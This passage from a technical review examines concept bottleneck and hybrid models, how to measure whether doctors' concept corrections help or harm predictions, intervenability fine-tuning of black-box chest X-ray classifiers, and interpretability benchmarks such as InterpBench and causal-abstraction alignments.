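The area under the intervention curve summarises accuracy over all numbers of corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1. The module raised this area by 0.0129 without being trained with corrections. Training it with corrections added another 0.0024, several times the variation between runs, and left accuracy without corrections about the same. But this training took 19 times as long as training the module without corrections, and nearly twice as long as training the whole CBM.

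This result is weak evidence about whether a head can learn to use corrections, because Hoffmann and colleagues froze the head and the concept predictor, so training could change only how a correction spreads to other concepts. The search for a black-box edit does not spread corrections in this way, since it holds the uncorrected concepts near their predicted values. A similar module could give the search better target values, but its effect on black boxes is untested.

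### When a correction makes the prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study harmful corrections in *hybrid* CBMs. The head of a hybrid CBM receives both the concept predictions and a *residual*. The residual is a set of numbers with no assigned meaning, and it can carry information that the labelled concepts leave out.

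A correction can make the diagnosis wrong if the residual doesn't change with the concepts. Suppose the residual encodes whether the effusion prediction is probably wrong, and the head reverses the effusion value whenever the residual indicates that it is. If the model misses a patient's effusion, the head reverses the wrong value and reaches the right diagnosis. If the doctor then corrects the value, the residual stays the same, so the head reverses the corrected value and gets the diagnosis wrong.

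Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes close to meeting two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards. These are that the residual contains all the information about the target that the concepts lack, and that the information about each concept stays in that concept's own unit. Neither condition restricts what the head does with a combination of values it never received in training.

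A black-box network could have the same problem, because the part of the activation that a concept edit doesn't change acts like an uncorrected residual. The studies of black-box edits haven't measured how often this does harm.

One existing remedy is an *endpoint loss*, the target loss after every concept has its true value. It doesn't constrain predictions after only some corrections, which is the usual situation for a doctor with little time. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a *monotonic loss*:

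L(mono) = E[ max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it) ]

Each batch starts with a random number of randomly chosen concepts already corrected, and the next concept to correct is also chosen at random. If a correction raises the loss, the increase is added as a penalty. For example, if a patient's loss goes from 0.60 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.20 over three corrections, only the second correction adds to the penalty, by 0.05. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the head and the residual, but not by changing the concept predictions.

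Their main test on real images used 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB. For each set, they trained a plain hybrid, a hybrid with the endpoint loss, and a hybrid with both the endpoint and monotonic losses, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. On average, correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 in the plain hybrids and lowered it by 0.0019 in those trained with the endpoint loss alone. With the endpoint loss alone, the average loss still rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. The largest rise along the way, averaged over the concept sets, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections was 77.94% for the plain hybrids, 78.21% with the endpoint loss and 78.11% with both losses.

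On these figures, the monotonic loss seems to make corrections safer with almost no downside. But Verghese and colleagues report changes in loss relative to each model's starting point, not the absolute loss before and after correction.

### Harm and useful gain

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examine what such figures leave out. For each correction, they subtract the loss before it from the loss after it. *Harm* is the average of the increases, with every decrease counted as zero, and *useful gain* is the average size of the decreases, with every increase counted as zero. It follows that

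corrected loss = starting loss + harm − useful gain

This holds for any model and any set of corrections, including edits to a black box, because it is only a way of sorting the same differences. Three invented models show how harm can mislead:

| Model | Starting loss | Harm | Useful gain | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.350 |
| Barely responsive | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.485 |
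| Poor start | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.470 |

Correcting the barely responsive model does a tenth as much harm and a tenth as much good as correcting the responsive one. A model that didn't respond at all would show no harm. The model that starts with poor predictions shows less harm and more useful gain than the responsive model, because poor predictions leave more room for improvement and less for damage. But its predictions are worse than the responsive model's both before and after correction.

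Verghese and colleagues average the loss over all images before subtracting, so increases for some patients can cancel decreases for others. In this notation, their measure is harm minus useful gain. It also falls when the starting loss rises.

### Worst-case training on breast ultrasound

The first test by Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images, one private and two public (BUSI and BUS-BRA). Experts had labelled six features of each lesion, such as its shape, margin and orientation, and the models had to predict whether it was malignant. The researchers trained CEMs with two objectives. *Mean-case training* averages the target loss over the possible corrections to an image, and *worst-case training* uses the largest of those losses. They trained on every combination of the three collections, with four data splits and six random seeds, for a total of 336 training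 runs.

To compare only the responses to corrections, they started both models from the mean-case model's uncorrected logits and added the change that each model's own corrections produced. They did this for all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six features. Pairing seven combinations of training data with three test collections gave 21 comparisons.

Worst-case training lowered harm in all 21, but it lowered useful gain by more, so the corrected loss was higher every time. The table shows the differences for models that the researchers trained and tested on the same collection:

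| Collection | Reduction in harm | Reduction in useful gain | Increase in corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

Choosing a model by its harm can therefore reduce the benefit of corrections. In a further analysis, each case received two corrections, and the researchers used separate data to choose between the two objectives, either by harm or by corrected loss. For BUS-BRA models with a linear head, choosing by harm reduced the share of cases in which corrections fixed a wrong diagnosis by 2.64 percentage points.

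The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are not independent confirmations. On a reserved set of 146 BUS-BRA cases, the corrected loss was again higher with worst-case training, by 0.0083, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0014 to 0.0206.

The models were also poor at predicting concepts. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate than the models for every feature. Worst-case training had a clear disadvantage only on images where the mean-case model predicted at most two thirds of the features correctly. On the other images, harm and useful gain fell by similar amounts. The disadvantage may therefore be smaller for networks with accurate probes, but the probes in Laguna and colleagues' X-ray experiments were mediocre too.

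### The monotonic loss on birds

Lai and colleagues then repeated the CUB experiment with 80 newly generated concept sets. The table shows how adding the monotonic loss changed models that already had the endpoint loss:

| Measure | Verghese and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in which the loss exceeds its start (percentage points) | −39.9 | −39.5 |
| Largest increase above the starting loss | −0.0050 | −0.0039 |
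| Accuracy without corrections (percentage points) | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Loss before correction | – | +0.0049 |
| Loss after some corrections | – | +0.0047 |
| Loss after all corrections | – | +0.0054 |

The original findings still held, but the absolute losses were higher at every stage in all 80 concept sets. The researchers calculated these figures after adjusting the models' overall confidence with a single number fitted on validation data. Without this adjustment, the losses were about 0.011 higher.

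The unadjusted models show most clearly how harm fell. Harm, measured as the increase in loss from the start of a sequence of corrections to its worst point, was 0.0042 lower with the monotonic loss than without it. Predictions were worse at both points, but the loss was 0.0111 higher at the start and only 0.0069 higher at the worst point.

Raising the loss before a correction reduces the monotonic loss penalty as much as lowering the loss after it. The ordinary target loss counteracts this increase, but Lai and colleagues found that the balance depends on the penalty's weight. When they used a weight of 1 instead of the published 100, they got 10% of the reduction in harm, and with a weight of 3 they got 28%. Neither weight clearly changed the loss after some corrections, but that loss rose at weights of 10 or more.

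The penalty also applies to individual patients' losses, even when a correction lowers the average loss. Of the penalty that remained on the training images after training, 83% came from steps that lowered the average loss. In a small synthetic example where every correction lowered the average loss, a penalty weight of 10 or more produced a head that didn't respond to the concepts at all.

These differences are small. In one CUB experiment, the loss before correction was about 0.74, so an increase of 0.005 is less than 1%, and accuracy hardly changed. But the harm that the penalty removed was equally small, and an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth. Someone who values predictable corrections might still accept the higher loss, but the reduction in harm is not evidence that predictions improved.

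Training with plain cross-entropy on partly corrected examples had the opposite effect, lowering the loss after some corrections by 0.0046 to 0.0072 without reducing harm. This control is the most similar of these experiments to fine-tuning for intervenability at β = 1, which also minimises the absolute loss after random corrections. The result is encouraging for that method, although it comes from hybrids with a concept layer.

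### Getting the same harm by rescaling

If a penalty reduces harm only by weakening the model's response to corrections, scaling down an unpenalised model's response should have the same effect. To test this, Lai and colleagues froze the starting predictions, the concept predictions and the residual, and trained only the weights that determine how a correction changes the output. The monotonic penalty reduced the harm from single corrections to 8.5% of its unpenalised level and the useful gain to 9.3%.

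The researchers then rescaled the responses of both models so that their harm matched on validation data. They tried five levels of harm, two training losses, and either one multiplier for all concepts or one for each. On test data, the two models' harm, useful gain and corrected loss agreed to within 0.0005 at 19 of the 20 planned settings. A few calculations failed at the twentieth, but the available results also agreed.

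A margin of 0.0005 is not especially strict, because it is about a quarter of the useful gain at the main setting, but all 19 results would also have fallen within half that margin. The models agree only on average. With one multiplier per concept, 12% of corrections helped under one model and hurt under the other, so the choice of model still matters to individual patients.

Rescaling also worked on the fully trained models. Multiplying the response of a model trained with only the endpoint loss by about 0.13 gave the same largest increase in loss as the monotonic penalty, with a lower absolute loss before, during and after correction. However, the average loss rose above its starting value in fewer of the correction orders with the penalty (45%) than with rescaling (61%).

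For black-box edits, λ acts partly like this multiplier. A smaller λ moves the activation less, which would usually reduce both harm and useful gain, so comparing the harm from two methods can mislead if they use different values of λ. Nobody appears to have run the rescaling test on a black box.

### IntCEM and the choice of start

In an appendix, Lai and colleagues compare IntCEM with a matching CEM that trained with random corrections only. They rescaled both responses to equal harm on validation data and measured the corrected loss from three starts. A negative figure favours IntCEM:

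| Starting predictions | Difference on BUS-BRA | Difference on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| The CEM's, for both models | +0.0427 | +0.00002 |
| IntCEM's, for both models | −0.0492 | −0.00004 |
| Each model's own | −0.3142 | +0.0152 |

The last row is the most relevant to deployment, since a deployed model starts from its own uncorrected predictions. On BUS-BRA, IntCEM was much better, but 0.2997 of its advantage in loss was already present before any correction. Its uncorrected loss was 0.68, compared with 0.98 for the CEM. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69, so the CEM was a weak baseline, probably because it was badly overconfident. On CUB, IntCEM was slightly worse, and all of that difference was present before correction. IntCEM's learned policy may have improved training in general, but there is no sign that it made the model much better at using corrections.

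In the first two rows, each model's responses worked better from its own starting predictions than from the other model's. This isn't surprising, since training fits a model's responses to its own predictions.

It also weakens the 21 ultrasound comparisons, all of which used the mean-case model's starting point. For the two public collections, Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison from the worst-case model's starting point, with rescaled responses and two kinds of head. One of the four results favoured worst-case training, and the other three were inconclusive. When each model kept its own starting point, the results for linear heads were also inconclusive. The ultrasound study therefore shows that lower harm can come with less help, but it does not show that mean-case training gives a hospital the better model.

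### Intervenability has the same weakness

Intervenability is the starting loss minus the corrected loss, which equals useful gain minus harm. Measuring harm alone favors models that barely respond to corrections, but these models score low on intervenability. Intervenability still shares harm's other problem, because a higher starting loss raises the score.

Lai and colleagues derive a formula that explains why:

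useful gain − harm = I + K₀ − K₁

I is the information that the corrections add about the target beyond what the input provides. It depends on the data and the choice of concepts, so it is the same for every model. K₀ is how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones before correction, and K₁ is how far they are after correction. A developer can raise intervenability by reducing K₁, which is the aim, or by increasing K₀, which only makes the network worse.

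Suppose two ways of fine-tuning the same X-ray classifier give these results:

| Network | Loss before edits | Loss after edits | Intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned, version 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned, version 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Both versions have seven times the intervenability of the untuned network. In version 1, the whole increase comes from better predictions after edits. A hospital that adopted version 2 would get worse predictions than from the untuned network, with or without edits. The two versions have the same intervenability score, but the absolute loss after the edit shows which is better.

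The loss before edits also matters. If doctors edit one film in ten, and those films are typical, the average loss over all films is 0.9 times the loss before edits plus 0.1 times the loss after them. This average is 0.498 for the untuned network, 0.486 for version 1 and 0.626 for version 2. The general training loss for intervenability is the same weighted average, with β equal to the share of films that doctors edit, so a developer who expects few corrections has a reason to set β well below 1.

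*Measuring What Matters* measures both a model's improvement over its own starting accuracy and its gain over a fixed baseline model, which doesn't depend on where the model started. For fine-tuning, the natural baseline is the untuned network without edits. If we apply the same idea to losses, version 1's loss is 0.14 lower than the baseline's, while version 2's is the same as the baseline's.

Laguna and colleagues' measure can favor a network whose predictions start out worse, but their main results are less affected by this problem. Training at β = 1 doesn't reward worse predictions before edits, and their intervention curves show how well each network performs without edits. On the X-rays, ranking without edits held up, so a worse start can't explain the benefit of edits. On CUB, accuracy without edits fell, so some of the larger improvement from edits may only make up for that loss.

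### Auditing a fine-tuned black box

A fine-tuned black box is easier to audit than most of these models because its encoder and probe are frozen, so the untuned and fine-tuned heads can receive exactly the same activations before and after each edit. A developer could calculate harm and useful gain for both heads on the same edits, then repeat the comparison relative to each head's own predictions before editing.

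The rescaling test would be especially informative for the X-ray classifiers, whose predictions didn't improve with edits before fine-tuning. If the untuned head gives no weight to the direction the probe moves the activation, no multiplier can make the head's response useful, and fine-tuning must have produced a new response. If the head already responds weakly in the right direction, a single multiplier might achieve much of what fine-tuning does. Laguna and colleagues' intervention curves can't distinguish between these two cases.

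Freezing the encoder also makes it possible to keep both heads, using the original for unedited films and the fine-tuned one for films with corrections. The starting loss would then not change. But switching heads can itself change the prediction, so a doctor who only confirmed the probe's output might see a different diagnosis.

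## Whether the probe still describes what the network uses

A hospital that fine-tunes a chest X-ray classifier will probably show doctors the probe's output beside each diagnosis to explain what the classifier found. This explanation can mislead them in three ways. The probe may no longer predict the concept accurately. The probe may be accurate while the diagnosis depends on something else. Or the explanation may be true of the fine-tuned classifier but not of the original, which matters when someone wants to understand the original's past decisions.

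### Concept scores after fine-tuning

Laguna and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could read the concepts from each network's activations on test data. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over concepts and over ten runs:

| Network | Synthetic | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned black box | 0.716 | 0.991 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.716 | 0.991 | 0.713 | 0.744 |
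| Multitask fine-tuning | 0.784 | 0.994 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.714 | 0.992 | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| CBM | 0.837 | 0.993 | – | 0.744 |

The first two rows match because fine-tuning for intervenability leaves the encoder frozen. The difference of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR presumably comes from refitting the classifier. Multitask fine-tuning, which changes the encoder, raised the score on all four datasets, most clearly on the synthetic data.

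The scores for the black boxes come from a separate logistic regression that Laguna and colleagues fitted for this evaluation, not from the probe that makes the edits. The post hoc CBM gives a hint of how the editing probe would score, since it combines the same encoder with a linear probe trained on the same images. Its scores on CIFAR-10 and MIMIC-CXR are nearly 0.04 lower than the untuned network's, probably because they come from that probe rather than the regression. A doctor may therefore be working with a less accurate probe than the first two rows suggest.

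On MIMIC-CXR, the black box had learned only whether a film showed any finding, yet its activations ranked the individual concepts about as well as the CBM did. The CBM was better at identifying positive cases (AUPR 0.224 versus 0.170). The black box's low concept Brier score (0.046) means little when findings are rare. For a finding in 5% of films, always predicting 5% would score 0.0475.

Laguna and colleagues warn that edits are meaningful only to the extent that the activations carry the concepts and the probe predicts them accurately. Otherwise the edited predictions are likely to be spurious.

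### How a moving encoder makes a probe stale

Training the encoder can make a fixed probe inaccurate without changing any of the network's predictions. Suppose training rotates every activation, and the head learns to reverse the rotation before doing its usual calculation. The network's output stays the same for every film. The activations hold the same information as before, so a new probe would be as accurate as the old one was. But the old probe still reads its original direction, which now mixes the concept with other things.

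The two-number classifier from the beginning shows the effect. Its second number, z₂, tracks effusions. The probe predicts an effusion when z₂ is above 0.5, while the head uses only z₁. If a patient without an effusion has the activation (0.9, 0.2), a rotation of 30 degrees changes z₂ to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.62, so the old probe now predicts an effusion.

A stale probe can also make edits look more effective than they are. For the patient with z = (0.3, 0.2), the prediction stayed at 0.12 when the doctor corrected her effusion. After the rotation, her activation is (0.16, 0.32). The edit raises the second number to 0.8, but when the head reverses the rotation, part of that change ends up in z₁, which rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The prediction rises to 0.59. Anyone who trains the encoder and keeps the old probe could therefore think the correction works, although the head still doesn't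 use effusions.

Joint training would have to keep the probe up to date. A developer could alternate between training the encoder and head on edited activations for some steps and refitting the probe on the new activations for the next round of edits. Refitting a linear probe on a few thousand images takes little compute, and this shortcut avoids the three-level optimisation. Another option is to add the concept loss to the total loss, as multitask fine-tuning does, so that training encourages the encoder to keep the concepts where the probe can detect them.

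Training the encoder along with the probe and the edits makes the probe a weaker check on the network. With a frozen encoder, the probe reads information that the encoder had stored for its own task. An encoder that is still training can learn to put the concept where the probe can read it, along with anything else that helps the prediction, so a high concept score partly measures how well that training went.

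Networks trained with interchange interventions are less sensitive to such changes. Suppose 20 neurons represent "effusion" and another 20 represent "fracture". If later training rotates the activations within the effusion block and the head reverses the rotation, swapping the whole block still works, but a rotation that mixes the two blocks breaks the swap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies the general problem of which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve the match between a given causal model and given blocks.

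### Two explanations for more effective edits

Corrections improved the X-ray classifiers' predictions after fine-tuning but not before. The head may now rely on the concept, in which case a high value along the probe's direction raises the predicted probability whether the encoder produced it or a doctor set it. Or the head may have adapted to edited activations, which differ from those in its original training, and may use the concept's value only when someone has edited it. A doctor could then learn little from the probe's output about predictions made without corrections.

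A small change to the two-number classifier shows how the second explanation could be true. Suppose z₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.8 on real films, and an edit that adds an effusion raises it to 1.1. Suppose the head's score is 10(z₁ − 0.5), plus 20 times any amount by which z₂ exceeds 0.9. For z₁ = 0.3, the prediction is σ(−2) = 0.12 on any real film, with or without an effusion. After the edit, it is σ(−2 + 4) = 0.88. The intervention curve would look excellent even though the head ignores effusions on every unedited film.

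Edits in the main experiments were probably large enough for this to happen, since λ was 0.8, twice the value at which many edited activations had already left the normal range on the synthetic data. The head for the synthetic data can't have a separate pathway for edits because it is linear, so moving an activation by a given amount changes its score equally whether or not the activation is unusual. The networks for AwA2, CUB and the X-rays had four fully connected layers after the image encoder, and the edits went in after the second. The two remaining layers formed the head, and they are enough for the kind of pathway in the example.

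The published results are mixed. Untuned networks responded better to edits at larger values of λ, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar activations were the main obstacle. But cosine-distance edits on AwA2 succeeded only after fine-tuning, which suggests that a head can adapt to a particular kind of edit. The loss of unedited accuracy on CUB fits both explanations.

Four tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

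| Test on the tuned head | If it relies on the concept | If it has only adapted to edits |
|---|---|---|
| Make small edits that stay among real activations | The prediction still changes, but less | The prediction hardly changes |
| Erase the probe's direction from unedited activations | Accuracy falls more than with the untuned head | Accuracy falls about as much as with the untuned head |
| Edit through a fresh probe | Edits work about as well | Edits may work less well |
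| Move activations equally far in random directions | No particular benefit over the untuned head | Less damage than with the untuned head |

Erasing the direction is the most informative of these because it tests the predictions that doctors would see when they make no corrections. Research on BERT's grammar has shown that erasure requires a method that removes little besides the concept and a control that removes random directions.

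The test is only useful if the fresh probe differs enough from the old one. Two linear probes fitted to the same activations and labels will find nearly the same direction, so the new one should be trained on different images or with dropout. A random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the probe's direction in the synthetic experiment's 256-dimensional activations, so moving along it barely affects the concept. It therefore tests whether the head has become more tolerant of unusual activations in general.

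Edits to false values would test only whether the head uses the edited value. If setting a patient's real effusion to "absent" lowers the predicted probability, the head does use it and hasn't merely become a better classifier. But the head in the example above could still pass this test while ignoring effusions on real films, because it could have a similar pathway for unusually low values.

Laguna and colleagues' comparisons don't establish whether the probe still describes what the network uses after fine-tuning. They varied λ and compared linear with nonlinear probes, but did both only on networks that hadn't been fine-tuned. They illustrate one edit that set concepts to false values, which changed the prediction from grizzly bear to polar bear, but don't report how often such edits succeed.

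### How unaligned neurons can share the work

A swap copies values that a real input produced, so it gives better evidence of what the network uses than an edit that pushes a neuron beyond its normal range. But ordinary IIT swaps only the aligned neurons, and the rest of the network can still take part in the calculation.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a causal model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three hidden nodes, only one of which is aligned. The aligned node computes 3x, the other two compute x and 2 − x, and the output is the sum of all three, which is always correct. Swapping the aligned node also gives the correct result. With x = 1 in the base and x = 4 in the source, the output is 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, as the causal model requires. But copying only the second node from the source gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, when the output should have stayed at 5. The two unaligned nodes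 both carry x and affect the output, but IIT does not detect this because their effects cancel.

*Strict IIT* adds a loss for the unaligned parts:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, U from s) )

Here b is the base, s is the source, U is an unaligned part of the network N, and y(b) is the correct output for the base. Since y(b) doesn't depend on the source, training penalises the network whenever swapping an unaligned part changes its answer. Strict IIT combines this loss with the IIT loss and the ordinary loss on unswapped inputs.

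The added loss restricts how unaligned neurons affect the prediction, but an effusion could still be easy to decode from them as long as the head doesn't use that information. A probe trained on the whole activation might therefore rely on those neurons, and part of any edit made through it could have no effect on the prediction.

### What the InterpBench networks do when researchers disturb them

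Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers whose inner workings are known in advance. For 85 of them, the causal model is a short program, such as one that removes repeated symbols from a sequence. A tool called Tracr compiles each program into a transformer with hand-set weights, and training then aligns a new transformer with the compiled one. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the aligned nodes form the network's *circuit*.

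The 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues evaluated in detail scored 100% on validation data for both interchange accuracy and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. Some networks added later scored slightly lower. One that counts how often each symbol occurs scored 99.92% and 99.62%.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks with plain IIT. The networks also reached 100% interchange accuracy, but swapping nodes outside the circuit often changed their output. A network can therefore reach perfect interchange accuracy even if the causal model leaves out part of what the network does.

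The researchers then disturbed the strictly trained networks in several ways:

| Disturbance outside the circuit | Result in the 16 networks |
|---|---|
| Swap one node | No effect in 12 networks; at most 9% of outputs change in the others |
| Replace one node with its average | At most 9% of outputs change |
| Set one node to zero | Up to 100% of outputs change in one network |
| Replace all nodes with their averages | Accuracy from 0% to 100% |

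Swapping a single node inside the circuit, by contrast, changed every output in 11 of the 16 networks.

The effect of setting nodes to zero may be harmless, because strict IIT allows an unaligned node to add a constant to the calculation, and zeroing the node removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues say the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but they note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

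The results are more worrying when all the unaligned nodes are replaced at once. Median accuracy on the 14 classification tasks was about 90%, but accuracy was only 63% for a program that just returns its input. On the two tasks with numerical answers, accuracy was 0% and 52.5%. The network that scored 0% computes the fraction of x's in a sequence, and an answer counted as right only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Widening the margin to 0.25 raises accuracy to 84.1%, but that is a generous margin for answers between 0 and 1.

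Gupta and colleagues point out that changing many nodes together can create activations unlike any the network has processed before. The original training procedure swapped only one unaligned node at a time, so the others could learn to compensate for it, which the researchers call *backup behaviour*. For the later networks, they select each unaligned node with 50% probability and swap all the selected nodes together, which makes it harder for the rest to compensate.

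Strict IIT worked on these tasks because each program completely determines the right answer. If the unaligned neurons in an X-ray classifier could not affect the diagnosis, however, every relevant feature of the film would have to pass through the aligned concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model. The classifier would lose any useful information outside the causal model, and access to that information is a main reason for starting from a black box. A developer could give the strictness loss a small weight, but the concepts would then describe only part of the decision. In a short test on four InterpBench tasks, lower weights made the unaligned nodes more influential, and higher weights reduced interchange accuracy.

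### Can a flexible enough alignment fit any network?

Sutter and colleagues proved that arbitrarily complex alignments can match any network to any algorithm. This result matters most to people who search for an alignment after the network is trained, usually by learning a map that transforms the activations before and after each swap.

The theorem's assumptions suggest how such a match is possible. Every input must produce a different activation at each layer, and every output must be reachable from some activation. A complex enough map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and turn a swapped set of variables into an activation that gives the required output. The network therefore doesn't need to compute those variables itself. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order, and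 that it solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of the Pythia language model on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect interchange accuracy throughout training, including at the random initial weights. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

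One reply is to require that an alignment work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its interchange accuracy on the test names was low. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But maps in their other experiments did work on unseen test inputs, so an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough protection.

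A second reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as part of a wider question about which operations on a network may count as evidence for an abstraction. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store information this way. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. They find the results from linear maps more believable but admit they can't justify this intuition formally, and they recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

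*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Simple rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but combining a rotation with another linear transformation made these false connections more likely.

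The objection doesn't apply directly to Laguna and colleagues' probe. An alignment map trains on the network's output after each swap, so it can learn whatever makes the swap succeed. The probe trains only on concept labels, not on whether edits change the prediction. Fine-tuning for intervenability changes the head instead. Successful edits then show that a head can learn to use what the editing procedure writes into the activation, but not that the original head used it.

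Sutter and colleagues' tests on random networks suggest a control in which a developer repeats the fine-tuning with an encoder that has random weights. If corrections improved predictions as much as they did with the trained encoder, their success would not be evidence that the trained encoder had learned anything about effusions.

### Explaining the tuned network or the original

Laguna and colleagues argue that not every model should be intervenable. Their exceptions are networks that already encode the concepts almost perfectly and cases where the concepts don't help to predict the target. In the second case, a network trained in the ordinary way shouldn't rely on the concepts and probably won't. They also suggest using intervenability, together with the probe, to find out whether a black box captures human concepts and uses them.

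Intervenability is less useful for diagnosing a network once the network has been trained to increase it. A low score before fine-tuning suggests, but does not prove, that the classifier makes little use of the concepts. Because fine-tuning raises the score directly, a high score afterward shows mainly that the training worked. A developer who wants to know what the classifier learned from its original data should therefore measure intervenability before fine-tuning and keep the result.

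Laguna and colleagues accurately describe their method as "faithful to the original architecture and representations". The tuned network has the same encoder as the original, so anything a probe finds in its activations is also true of the original. But findings about how the tuned network uses those activations don't carry over, because its head is different. If a patient asks whether an effusion influenced the original classifier's decision last year, editing the tuned classifier could give the wrong answer.

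The two networks also make different predictions even without edits. On MIMIC-CXR, fine-tuning lowered the Brier score from 0.444 to 0.314. Even if those scores are sums over both classes, this drop means the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' probabilities for the same film is at least about 7 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from better calibration, which doesn't necessarily change the films that look most suspicious. Comparing the networks film by film would show how often they disagree about a diagnosis.

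A good argument for changing a network to explain it is that users need to understand the network they use. Once a hospital has replaced its old classifier, doctors need to know how the new one will respond to their corrections, not how the old one worked. Likewise, people don't generally object to a concept bottleneck model on the grounds that a different network would reason differently.

Altered networks can also help researchers study unaltered ones indirectly. Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so researchers can't use those models to check whether a circuit-finding method is right. InterpBench provides altered networks whose circuits are known. On its 16 main networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which nodes to keep, although earlier tests had found little difference between the two. Gupta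 and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results on large ones.

But training a network to have a known circuit also gives it unusual properties. The InterpBench networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them to perfect scores, and the small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on them. Their circuits are also unusually well separated from the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model, swapping a node in a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. (These figures exclude the first feed-forward layer, which the earlier work didn't study.) A method that does well on a sharply separated circuit may therefore do worse on a network like GPT-2.

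Fine-tuning can make a mislabelled probe more influential, which is the strongest reason for caution with a medical classifier. The "effusion" probe discussed earlier actually detects chest drains. During fine-tuning, the software writes true effusion values along the drain direction, so the head learns to treat that direction as evidence of an effusion. On later films that nobody corrects, the encoder still uses that direction to represent drains. If a patient's effusion has cleared but the drain is still in place, the head would treat the drain as evidence of an effusion and give it more weight than before fine-tuning.

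The X-ray datasets have the labels needed for a first check, because one of the thirteen concepts is "support devices", a broad category that includes tubes and lines. A developer could take films with no effusion and compare how often the probe wrongly detects one when a support device is present and when it is absent. Running the original and fine-tuned heads on the same films would show whether fine-tuning had made the diagnosis more sensitive to the probe's mistakes.
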